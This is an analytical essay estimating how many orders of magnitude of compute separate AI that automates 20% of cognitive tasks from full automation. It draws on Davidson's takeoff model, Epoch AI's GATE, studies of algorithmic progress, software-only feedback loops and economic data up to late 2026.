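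Developers can still make training runs much larger. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running at full speed for nine months, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly two orders of magnitude more than Grok 4 took. Real training runs don't reach full speed, but at a third of it the site could still support a run twenty times as large as Grok 4's. Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice as much computing power as Colossus 2 by January 2028.

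If the largest training run tripled in size each year from Grok 4, it would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, as Edelman and Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, also expected on the Epoch AI podcast, and 10³⁰ FLOP about two years later. A nine-month run of 10³⁰ FLOP would need the equivalent of 44 million H100s at full speed, or about thirty sites like Colossus 2. The chips would cost about $500 billion at late-2025 prices. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the same computing power would cost only about $45 billion six years later, so 10³⁰ FLOP is not an absolute limit. But it is reasonable to suppose that rapid growth ends there, which fits Besiroglu's forecast of three or four more orders of magnitude.

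### What if physical compute stops at 10³⁰ FLOP?

Going from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP is an increase of 3.3 orders of magnitude. If the gap is ten orders counted from Grok 4, better algorithms would have to supply the other 6.7. That would take 14 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and 8.6 years if they improve sixfold. Physical compute would grow by 3.3 orders in about seven years, even at threefold growth a year. Since algorithms would be improving during those same years, the time to cross the gap depends only on them.

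These figures assume that physical compute stops growing. If developers instead kept their budgets flat, cheaper chips would still add about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. Over the whole period, that growth would shorten the 14 years to about 10 and the 8.6 years to about 7.

Developers might cross a gap of four orders before physical compute reaches its limit. If the gap began today, and physical compute grew fivefold a year while algorithms improved threefold, crossing it would take 3.4 years and use 2.4 of the 3.3 orders by which physical compute can still grow. But if reaching Davidson's 20% mark uses up most of that growth, algorithms will have to supply nearly all of the four orders, which would take about eight years at threefold improvement a year or five at sixfold.

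### Would algorithms keep improving at the same rate?

All these calculations multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that the two grow independently. There is now good evidence against this assumption. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its improved parts with older versions, one at a time and in combination. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half of the compute. Together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about eight, compared with the factor of 22 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

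Much of the missing progress depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and measured how quickly their errors fell as compute increased. After they subtracted the error that no model could avoid, the remainder was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

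*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* used a smaller exponent, 1.18, from an earlier study of speech models. With that exponent, the advantage grows by a factor of 1.5 for each order of magnitude. The reviewer concluded that forecasts might be far too cautious. If advances on this scale came every five to ten years, and three more arrived before full automation, a model like Davidson's could underestimate the gains from algorithms by a factor of several million.

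That calculation assumes training compute rises from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP. If physical compute grows only from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10³⁰, an exponent of 1.18 makes the extra gain from each advance about fourfold, so three advances add less than two orders of magnitude. With the newer exponent of 1.39, each advance would add about 1.3 orders. These gains would be substantial but would stop when physical compute stopped growing.

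The same finding also gives a reason to expect slower progress. If a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, measured algorithmic efficiency rises whenever developers build a larger transformer, even if nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train ever larger transformers with one further improvement, a design called mixture of experts, that makes them twice as efficient at any size. Efficiency in this example grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow after the initial doubling when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecast that starts from today's models should measure efficiency against ordinary transformers, because developers already have them.

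Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two innovations, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe, account for 88% of the algorithmic progress they could explain, counted in orders of magnitude. Both innovations save more compute at larger scales. The researchers warn that if this pattern continues, limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the possible slowdown, apparently from an earlier version of the same results. With compute growing as it did between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the 6.7 orders of magnitude that must come from algorithms would take 24 years instead of 14.

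I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, and neither estimate deserves it.

The 24-year estimate assumes one fixed level of compute, and a higher level would give a faster rate of progress. The estimate also depends mainly on one rare event, the arrival of the transformer. The experiments behind the estimate used models with at most 29 million parameters, so applying their results to the training runs of 2023 requires extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, their estimate of total progress by 2023 ranged from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold, around a central estimate of 3,360-fold.

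Larger training runs may also make new kinds of progress possible. Forethought cites studies in which mixture of experts has an advantage well above twofold that grows with compute. It also points to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which seems to work poorly on small models because they solve too few problems to learn from. Developers with 10³⁰ FLOP might therefore find methods that nobody could have discovered with 10²⁶. Past rates would then be a poor guide to what happens after physical growth ends, and progress could be faster or slower.

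Erdil suggested to the Future of Life Institute that threefold progress began only with deep learning. This raises a similar worry, because developers also started to increase compute rapidly then. One explanation is that researchers need a lot of compute to test their ideas. If so, algorithmic progress would slow along with growth in the supply of chips, even if the resulting algorithms worked equally well at every scale.

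Barnett's warning that narrow tests overstate general progress still applies. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of the work that matters economically. If only half of the measured progress, in orders of magnitude, applies to work in general, a sixfold yearly gain becomes about 2.4-fold. If physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year, ten orders of magnitude would then take about nine years instead of 6.8. If physical compute is limited to 10³⁰ FLOP, they would take about 17 years instead of 8.6.

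### Can developers spend more on running the model instead?

A developer who can't afford a larger training run can let a smaller model work longer on each problem. Davidson wrote that experiments supported replacing at least a few orders of magnitude of training compute this way, and that a theoretical argument seemed to allow replacing an almost unlimited amount. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* disputes the theoretical argument. In the reviewer's own mathematical model, working longer can replace at most about three orders of magnitude of training compute.

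Three orders of magnitude would shrink a gap of ten to seven, which would take 4.7 years to cross at thirtyfold growth a year. If physical compute is limited to 10³⁰ FLOP, algorithms would have to supply only 3.7 orders instead of 6.7, which would take 7.8 years at threefold improvement a year and 4.8 at sixfold. This assumes that developers use the exchange only at the far end of the gap.

However, at *GATE*'s default rate, replacing three orders of magnitude of training compute would take a millionfold increase in the compute used to run the model, so a task that costs one cent to run would cost $10,000. That might be worthwhile for designing a drug, but not for answering an email. The chips that run the model would also be unavailable for training its successor.

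Developers have already used part of this saving. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. Every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so their sixfold rate for algorithms includes some of the benefit. Subtracting the full three orders of magnitude from the gap and then applying the sixfold rate would count that part of the benefit twice.

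## Could AI that helps build AI shorten the crossing to a few years?

If AI does some of the work of designing chips and improving algorithms, and helps earn the money for both, effective compute should grow faster as developers cross the gap. In Davidson's simulations, this help makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. The median time from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them is about three years. But that estimate is for gaps of three or four orders of magnitude, and a rough extrapolation to ten orders gives about a decade.

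### How AI's work feeds back into effective compute

The Full Takeoff Model runs in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying algorithmic efficiency, chip performance per dollar and spending on that run. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. The newly automated tasks then raise output and speed up research on chips and algorithms, so all three factors are larger at the next step.

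If AI automates half of all tasks, people move to the other half, which then has twice as many workers per task. AI at least keeps up on the tasks it took over, so output doubles. Developers can also run many more copies of the AI than there were workers, which raises output further until the tasks that only people can do hold it back. Davidson's best guess about this bottleneck allows up to another factor of four, for a total of eight. If AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, so automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. Automating 20% of tasks raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% raises it by a factor of 4 to 64.

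Higher output pays for larger training runs, but this effect starts small. If growth in world output rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run grows only four percentage points faster.

The effect on research is stronger. Davidson applies the same formula to research, replacing a year's output with a year's research. He also expects AI research to be easier to automate than the average job, so AI might do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy. That would multiply the amount of research by 1.7 to 4.6 under the formula.

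Some tasks need machines and buildings, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up chip research about a hundredfold. For research on algorithms, the equipment is the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

Some of the acceleration in the model comes from increased investment, not from AI's own work. After investors "wake up", spending on chip research grows by about 17% a year instead of about 4%, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit.

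### Why twice the research brings less than twice the progress

Epoch AI writes out the link between research and progress as an equation in *GATE*:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

Here S is the efficiency of algorithms, R is the amount of research, and θ sets the starting speed. The exponent λ measures how well research can be divided among more researchers, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy improvements run out. A matching equation covers chips, and Davidson's model uses equations of the same kind.

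Epoch AI estimates λ for human researchers at 0.4, based mainly on the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. With that value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 32%, since some of them duplicate one another's work and some steps can't happen in parallel. The default φ for algorithms is 0.32, so each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 20%. If research grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, and each doubling of research then brings λ/φ, or 1.25, doublings of efficiency.

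For chips, the same ratio is about five. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives historical figures consistent with this. Investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold, which is 4.8 doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment.

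In GATE, R is money, which buys less progress than the ratio of 1.25 suggests. Erdil told the Future of Life Institute that competent researchers are scarce, so some of any extra spending raises their pay. Epoch AI therefore lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14, so a doubling of spending eventually brings only 0.44 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. AIs that can do research would ease this shortage because developers could copy them.

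The equation also shows why coding assistants can be useful without changing the pace of AI much. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, 80,000 Hours estimated that AI had made researchers at the leading companies perhaps 3 to 30% more productive. With λ at 0.4, that speeds up progress by 1 to 11%. The estimate will soon be out of date, because the effect grows as AI moves from helping with code to running whole experiments.

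### Three years from 20% to 100%

In the Full Takeoff Model, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years with the best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude and no help from AI. With AI's help, it takes about five. Across Davidson's 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median gap is smaller, at 3.3 orders of magnitude, which shortens the crossing to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortens it by roughly another year.

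The table gives the results in years, both for Davidson's usual median requirement for full automation and for a much lower one.

| Share of simulations that cross at least this fast | Median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 |

A lower requirement speeds up the crossing because it leaves less room for a large gap and because AI reaches the 20% mark while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. A developer can then cross an order of magnitude or more just by using a larger share. Davidson calculates that crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude would take only two to three years even without AI's help.

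Davidson adjusts the simulation results. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a crossing in under a year, because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also expects crossings to take about 30% longer than in the model, which leaves out delays in collecting data, putting AI to work and moving people to new tasks. For the lower requirement, he puts the chance of a crossing in under one year at about 40%, under three years at 70% and under ten years at 90%. For his usual requirement, the figures are 25%, 50% and 80%.

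Most of the acceleration comes near the end. In the median simulation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.9 years a decade before full automation. The doubling time falls to 1.2 years two years before full automation, and to about ten weeks one year before. Chips follow almost the same pattern. Over that decade, the doubling time of world output falls from 21 years to about eight months. Davidson thinks the model's figures for world output are too high, because it assumes that firms use AI as soon as it can do a job.

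The early part of this path now looks too slow. The studies in the previous section found that algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, so efficiency doubles in about four to eight months rather than the three years assumed here. Davidson chose a slower rate than most measurements suggested because those measurements came from narrow tests. But the difference is large enough that the model could overstate the time it takes to cross the early part of the gap, even if it is right about how much AI helps.

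### What would the model give for a gap of ten?

Davidson published no result for ten orders of magnitude, which is outside the range of one to eight that he considers plausible, but his simplified calculation can be roughly extrapolated. It assumes that one order comes from using a larger share of the world's chips, and that other sources increase effective compute by about 0.4 orders a year. Without AI's help, four orders would then take about eight years and ten would take about 22. Extra bottlenecks in the full model raised the four-order estimate from eight years to 12, and the same proportional increase would raise the ten-order estimate to about 34. If AI's help again makes the crossing 2.5 times as fast, ten orders would take between 9 and 14 years.

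That is close to the slowest tenth of Davidson's simulations. It also fits his tests of different settings, where he found it hard to produce a crossing of more than ten years unless full automation took at least 10³⁸ FLOP. Full automation would take about that much if it were ten orders of magnitude above the 20% mark.

Ten orders of magnitude would take 6.8 to 9.3 years at the recent growth rates in the previous section, with no extra help from AI. The extrapolated crossing includes AI's help but is no faster, because the model starts from such a slow rate. Davidson's factor of 2.5 shouldn't be applied to the recent figures, which would shorten them to about three or four years. Much of the recent growth came from rising budgets, which can't keep rising at this rate for long, and the factor applies to a path on which that source of growth soon runs out.

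### Why a larger gap can bring full automation sooner

A larger gap takes longer to cross, but in Davidson's model it also brings full automation earlier, as long as the compute needed for full automation stays the same. If that requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to six lowers the 20% mark from 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰, so AI becomes useful with a hundredth of the compute. Investors notice it sooner, and it has more time to help with research before it can do the hardest tasks.

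When Davidson varied these settings, making the crossing two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years, so the 20% mark must have come about five years later. With a smaller gap, the change starts later but happens faster.

This result depends on which end of the gap is fixed. The reader who attributed a gap of ten orders of magnitude to Barnett was counting from GPT-4. If the start is fixed at an existing model, a larger gap puts full automation further away. Two people who agree that the gap is large can therefore draw opposite conclusions about the date, depending on whether they infer that useful AI must come early or that full automation must come late.

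A very long crossing is also implausible under the model. Davidson argues that AI able to add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output would attract enormous investment and speed up research, so decades can't pass between that AI and full automation unless full automation needs an extreme amount of compute. He thinks delaying full automation until after 2060 would probably take both a very high compute requirement and a small gap, so that little useful AI arrived beforehand to speed up the research.

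### What changes when investment responds to incentives

Erdil told the Future of Life Institute that Epoch AI built GATE mainly because Davidson's fixed investment rules could produce unreasonable decisions when users chose extreme settings. GATE's planner can spend heavily before AI has had much effect, because its decisions take future returns into account.

Expanding quickly is expensive, however. Chip factories take about 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, according to data on 635 projects cited in *GATE*, and they depend on specialised equipment that is itself hard to produce faster. Epoch AI represents this with a cost that rises steeply with the speed of expansion. At the default settings, the cost of new computing power is the normal cost multiplied by

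((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

where x is the amount bought in a year as a fraction of what already exists. If x is 0.25, computing power costs about twice as much as normal. If x is 1, it costs ten times as much, and if x is 2, it costs 39 times as much. The planner therefore spreads its purchases over time. Since about 30% of the existing computing power wears out or becomes obsolete each year, some of those purchases only replace old chips.

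These defaults are probably too severe for the past few years. They imply that the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in AI chip sales should have made computing power roughly ten times as expensive as normal, but performance per dollar kept improving. The penalty may become more realistic once developers need new power plants and factories rather than a larger share of what existing ones produce.

GATE also limits how far technology can improve. Algorithms and chips improve at a rate proportional to the orders of magnitude left before their ceilings, so halfway to a ceiling they improve at half the original speed. By default, after the start of 2025, chips can gain five orders of magnitude in performance per dollar, and algorithms can gain about four in efficiency. These gains total about nine orders of magnitude, but 10.8 separate the largest training run of early 2025 from full automation.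 The planner has to cover the rest by buying more chips and running models for longer.

The limit on how much better algorithms can reduce training compute is one of the least certain numbers in the model. *GATE* mentions a theoretical argument that a leading image-recognition program could have been trained with 10 billion times less compute. Comparing Davidson's compute requirement with the computing a brain does by age 30 suggests that a trillion-fold reduction is possible. Epoch AI chose a factor of about 10,000, largely because algorithms had improved that much since 2014 and it seemed more likely than not that they could do so again. Its range is from 50 to 100 million.

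Erdil told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that GATE, with its default settings, gives sizeable economic effects in three or four years and full automation in 10 or 15. The period between the two is therefore about 6 to 12 years, compared with five in Davidson's best-guess run. Most of that difference may come from the size of the compute gap, which is 5.9 orders of magnitude by default in GATE and four in Davidson's model. Each order of magnitude takes one to two years in GATE and 1.25 in Davidson's.

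In GATE's default path, the gap measured from early 2025 is close to the disputed ten orders of magnitude, and crossing it again takes a decade or more. Running the AI for longer can replace up to 2.5 of those orders, so training runs need to grow by only 8.3. Erdil warns against treating the result as a forecast. He sees the model mainly as a way to work out what a person's combined assumptions imply.

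Real investors may invest more slowly than the planner, since a company pays for its research but competitors share the benefits. *GATE* has an optional setting for this, which by default divides the perceived effect of research spending by eight. Another setting makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate everything. Epoch AI expects this doubt to reduce early investment, though Erdil points out that it could also increase it, because building a larger model is a way to find out.

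### Could better algorithms drive the loop on their own?

Chips take years to design and manufacture, but developers can copy a better algorithm to every data centre in a day. Progress could therefore accelerate with hardly any new hardware, through a software-only loop in which AI researchers improve algorithms and the better algorithms allow more AI researchers, and more capable ones, to run on the same chips.

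The computing power to run AI researchers already exists. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI, and argues that existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of engineers if models were good enough. Erdil is much more sceptical about the loop, but the figures in his essay for Epoch AI lead to a similar number. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, which matches about four million human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Even if AI used computing power no more efficiently than a brain does, 0.25% of those chips could have run 10,000 researchers.

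Suppose the amount of research, R, rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, S, because better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips. Under the research equation, the growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − φ). The loop accelerates if λ is larger than φ, meaning that a doubling of research brings more than one doubling of efficiency.

The estimate of 1.25 barely meets this condition, so each doubling would take only about 5% less time than the one before. Davidson guesses that the first doubling after full automation of cognitive work would take a month or less. If it took one month, the equation would give infinitely many doublings within about a year and a half. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, but efficiency could still rise by several orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks such a loop is more likely than not.

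Kokotajlo thinks 2.5 fits the evidence better than 1.25, which he considers too low. In 2023 he ran the Full Takeoff Model with 2.5, a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a gap of two orders of magnitude. In that run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028. This is much faster than Davidson's path, but Kokotajlo chose the settings to reflect what he already expected, so the result isn't independent support for his forecast.

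Erdil's main objection in his Epoch AI essay is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and data from the real world. If developers multiplied the number of AI researchers but kept everything else the same, he expects the shortage of experiments and data to stop the acceleration. He also pointed out to the Future of Life Institute that rapid algorithmic progress has coincided with rapid growth in compute, which fits this view.

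In a simple version of the equation, research depends partly on researchers and partly on computing power for experiments, and the supply of chips is fixed. The loop then accelerates only if researchers account for more than 80% of the combined weight under the estimate of 1.25, or more than 40% under Kokotajlo's 2.5. The researchers' weight is hard to estimate from past data because the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together.

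Davidson's own model uses a stricter bottleneck, in which no number of researchers can fully make up for a shortage of experiments. A software-only loop would then eventually slow down, and the question is how far it would get first. Davidson accepts that experiments and months-long training runs might slow the loop, but still expects AI to take less than a year to go from matching people at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them.

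Erdil also doubts that AI will automate research much earlier than other remote work, because writing code and reasoning about results are only part of a researcher's job, and the rest is as messy as work anywhere else. The loop can speed up only the part of the gap that remains when AI becomes able to take over research. On a straight-line curve with a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI that can do 80% of tasks has one order left. If it could take over research only at that point, even a very fast software loop would save little time on the crossing. If it could do so at the 20% mark, the loop could speed up all four orders.

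Erdil concedes that his arguments "are not very strong". If they fail, he thinks a software-only loop is about as likely as not, and overall he gives it about a 10% chance within a decade. He counts a loop only if algorithms improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubles. A loop that made progress three times as fast would not count, but it would still shorten the crossing considerably.

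### A loop through the whole economy

Erdil finds it more plausible that AI will first automate much of the economy, which will then produce far more chips, data and power. He doesn't expect progress to accelerate much before then. 80,000 Hours associates this view mainly with economists, who usually expect the acceleration to last 5 to 20 years. People who emphasise the software loop imagine it lasting 3 to 12 months.

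The economic loop keeps going only if more computing power earns enough to pay for still more. 80,000 Hours reports that the computing power of frontier AI companies has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, and takes this as a sign that the loop is already operating. But companies also buy more chips when they expect more customers, so computing power and revenue would rise together even if extra computing power did little to attract customers.

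In April 2025, Erdil estimated that AI earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100's worth of computing power, about the same as world output per person. He found that this figure had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT, although models had improved greatly. Revenue had grown because companies ran more chips. Adding chips is enough for steady expansion, but there was no sign of acceleration, which would require each chip to earn more as AI improved.

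The need for physical work also limits the economic loop. 80,000 Hours argues that without advanced robots, extra AI would eventually have so little useful left to do that a new chip would earn less than it cost. This limit may not take effect until after AI has crossed Davidson's gap, which covers only cognitive tasks. GATE's gap includes manual work, so crossing it requires robots as well.

### How many orders could a software loop cover?

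According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that once AI could do AI research, it would most likely compress about three years of progress into one, and possibly as many as ten years. The essay treats each year of progress as a threefold improvement in algorithms. Three years of progress would therefore be a 27-fold improvement, enough to turn ten million digital workers into 270 million a year later on the same chips.

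A factor of 27 is 1.4 orders of magnitude, about a third of Davidson's gap of four and a seventh of a gap of ten. Ten years of progress in a single year would give 4.8 orders, enough to cross the smaller gap but less than half of the larger one. If algorithms had been improving sixfold a year instead, three years of progress would give 2.3 orders and ten years would give 7.8.

Growth in physical compute could supply part of the increase. If it reaches 10³⁰ FLOP and then stops, algorithms would have to supply 6.7 of ten orders of magnitude counted from Grok 4. To do that in three years, they would have to improve about 170-fold a year, which is three to five times the recent pace measured in orders of magnitude. That is within the range Davidson considers possible, but AI would have to do most of the research from the start, and the pace would have to hold as improvements became harder to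 find. The total improvement in algorithms would also be well above the four orders of magnitude that GATE allows by default.

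## What does the record up to late 2026 say about the size of the gap?

By early November 2026, AI could probably not yet do 20% of cognitive tasks, the point from which Davidson counts the gap. Its measured effect on the economy is closer to what one would expect from AI that does about 1% of them. This limits what we can learn from the record about the size of the gap, because a gap of four orders of magnitude and a gap of ten imply almost the same progress until AI passes 20%.

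### How much does AI add to the economy?

Some of the best revenue figures come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second. Annualized, that is about $68 billion, which is about a seventh of the $500 billion that marks 1% of cognitive tasks on Davidson's scale and less than a hundredth of the $10 trillion that marks 20%.

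AI would already be at the 1% mark if its total value to users were about seven times Anthropic's revenue. That seems plausible, since customers presumably get more out of AI than they pay for it, and Anthropic is only one of several large sellers. Reaching 20% would take nearly 150 times Anthropic's revenue, which seems implausible. Even so, Anthropic's revenue is now about a seventh of the 1% mark, a big change from 2024, when OpenAI's revenue was less than a hundredth of it.

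The same accounts give a crude idea of AI's part in economic growth. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months. That comes to about $35 billion, some $32 billion more than the year before. The increase is about 0.03% of world output, or about a hundredth of the 3% by which world output normally grows each year. This comparison leaves out what customers gained by using Claude, but it includes sales that only replaced spending on other software.

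A boom in data-centre building can raise growth before AI has automated much, because construction adds to national output even if the AI inside never does anything useful. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) puts about half of this before the end of 2030. These commitments reflect what Anthropic expects to earn rather than what AI produces today. They average about $105 billion a year until 2030, well above the company's current revenue, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

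Surveys of firms suggest that many use AI but few use it heavily. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census Bureau's results up to October 2026. About 41% of US firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from about 30% in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the share was 21 to 24%. Figures from before November 2025 are much lower but aren't comparable, because the Bureau was then asking only about AI used to produce goods or services. A firm can answer yes however little it uses AI.

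Small firms report little effect on jobs even in a group where AI use is more common. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers an August survey of 2,473 business owners who had taken part in a Goldman Sachs programme. Although 86% used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Of the users, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added staff. These owners are not typical, since they reported using AI at about four times the rate of small firms in the Census survey.

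The broadest evidence on productivity comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

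Under Davidson's formula, a 1.4% rise corresponds to automating between 0.5% and 1.4% of tasks. Executives may be poor judges of productivity, and Yotzov and colleagues published their first results in February, before the latest models came out. But the executives' expectations for the next three years still imply a figure near 1%.

These figures measure use rather than ability, so AI could be well past 1% by Davidson's definition without the figures showing it. The slower firms are to adopt AI, the further past 1% it could be.

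### A recalibration that assumes the gap

A 2025 recalibration of Davidson's model was meant to rely on AI's abilities instead of its revenue. It assumes AI is about to enter "crunch time", the period between AI that can automate a small but significant share of work and AI that can automate all of it. Its two changes to the model together move the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2028.

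The first change raises the starting growth rate of effective compute from Davidson's 2.5-fold a year to 12-fold. This alone moves the projected date of full automation to late 2034. It is the less controversial change because it uses Epoch AI's measurements of training compute and algorithms.

The second change lowers the compute needed for full automation by nearly four orders of magnitude, from Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The author estimated that systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that the effective compute behind them was about 10²⁷ FLOP, with 2022 as the base year. Davidson's curve has six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, of which about 5.3 remain after 2.5%. Adding those 5.3 orders to 10²⁷ gives the new figure.

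This calculation assumes a gap of six orders of magnitude, so its result can't be evidence for that gap. If the total from 1% to 100% were instead ten orders of magnitude and the curve had the same shape, about 8.8 orders would remain, and full automation would take about 7 × 10³⁵ FLOP, close to Davidson's original figure. The 2.5% estimate fits equally well whether the gap is small and the compute requirement for full automation is low, or both are large.

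The author's alternative scenarios also vary the gap. In the aggressive scenario, the author assumes that late-2024 AI could automate 10% of research tasks and that the gap from 1% to full automation is 4.5 orders of magnitude. In the conservative scenario, the author assumes that late-2024 AI could automate 1% of those tasks and that the gap is eight orders of magnitude, which gives a requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP.

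The 2.5% is also uncertain, as the author accepts. One piece of support is a set of research engineering problems from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI can work on its own. On these problems, the best models of late 2024 matched human researchers who had worked for about four hours. Another is a guess that AI researchers might pay $500 a month for AI tools, or a little over 1% of a $500,000 salary. Neither measures what share of a researcher's job the models could take over.

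The 2.5% also refers only to AI research, while Davidson's six orders of magnitude cover all cognitive work. Davidson expects the share of tasks AI can do to be about twice as high in research as in general, so 2.5% of research might mean only about 1% of the economy. All six orders of magnitude would then remain, and the requirement would be about 10³³ FLOP.

The central scenario makes forecasts for the ends of 2025 and 2026, and the record so far is mixed:

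| Forecast | By the end of | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies' revenue rises three- to tenfold | 2025 | Fits Anthropic, whose revenue in early 2026 was over five times its average quarter in the first nine months of 2025 |
| AI can automate at least 10% of AI research tasks | 2025 | No independent measurement |
| AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks | 2026 | No independent measurement |
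| Investment surges | 2026 | Fits Anthropic's computing commitments |
| Mass layoffs in certain industries because of AI | 2026 | Not visible in the surveys, though averages could hide them |

The forecasts that did well were about money, which shows how fast the industry is growing but not how far AI is from automating all work. The forecasts that bear on that gap are the hardest to check. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, but writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's headcount also grew by about 170% over the year, so it evidently still had plenty of work for people.

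The author also expected AI to be able to do about 30% of cognitive work in 2026, but the economic data don't show this. With two months left in the year, the aggressive scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, looks wrong.

### Testing four orders against ten

To illustrate what each gap would have implied, suppose AI could do 1% of tasks when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Suppose also that effective compute then grew 12-fold a year for three and a half years, a total of 3.8 orders of magnitude.

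On Davidson's curve, the first two orders of magnitude raise the share of tasks AI can do from 1% to 20%. The other 1.8 add 20 percentage points per order, so by September 2026 AI could do about 56% of tasks. If the rise from 1% to 100% is instead spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude, each adds about ten points, and AI could do just under 40% of tasks by the same date.

Neither result resembles the economy of 2026. If firms had put all of that ability to use, output would have grown at least 2.3-fold in the first case and 1.6-fold in the second, according to Davidson's formula. AI would be doing work worth $28 trillion a year in the first case and $19 trillion in the second, at 2020 pay. The ten-order curve is closer to the truth, but both curves are too far off for the difference to matter much.

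The test's result depends heavily on the assumed starting date. The table shows the same calculation with later dates, with Davidson's curve drawn as a straight line between 1% and 20%.

| Date when AI could do 1% of tasks | Orders of magnitude since then | Davidson's curve in September 2026 | Even rise over ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 3.8 | 56% | 39% |
| March 2024 | 2.7 | 34% | 28% |
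| March 2025 | 1.6 | 16% | 17% |
| March 2026 | 0.5 | 6% | 6% |

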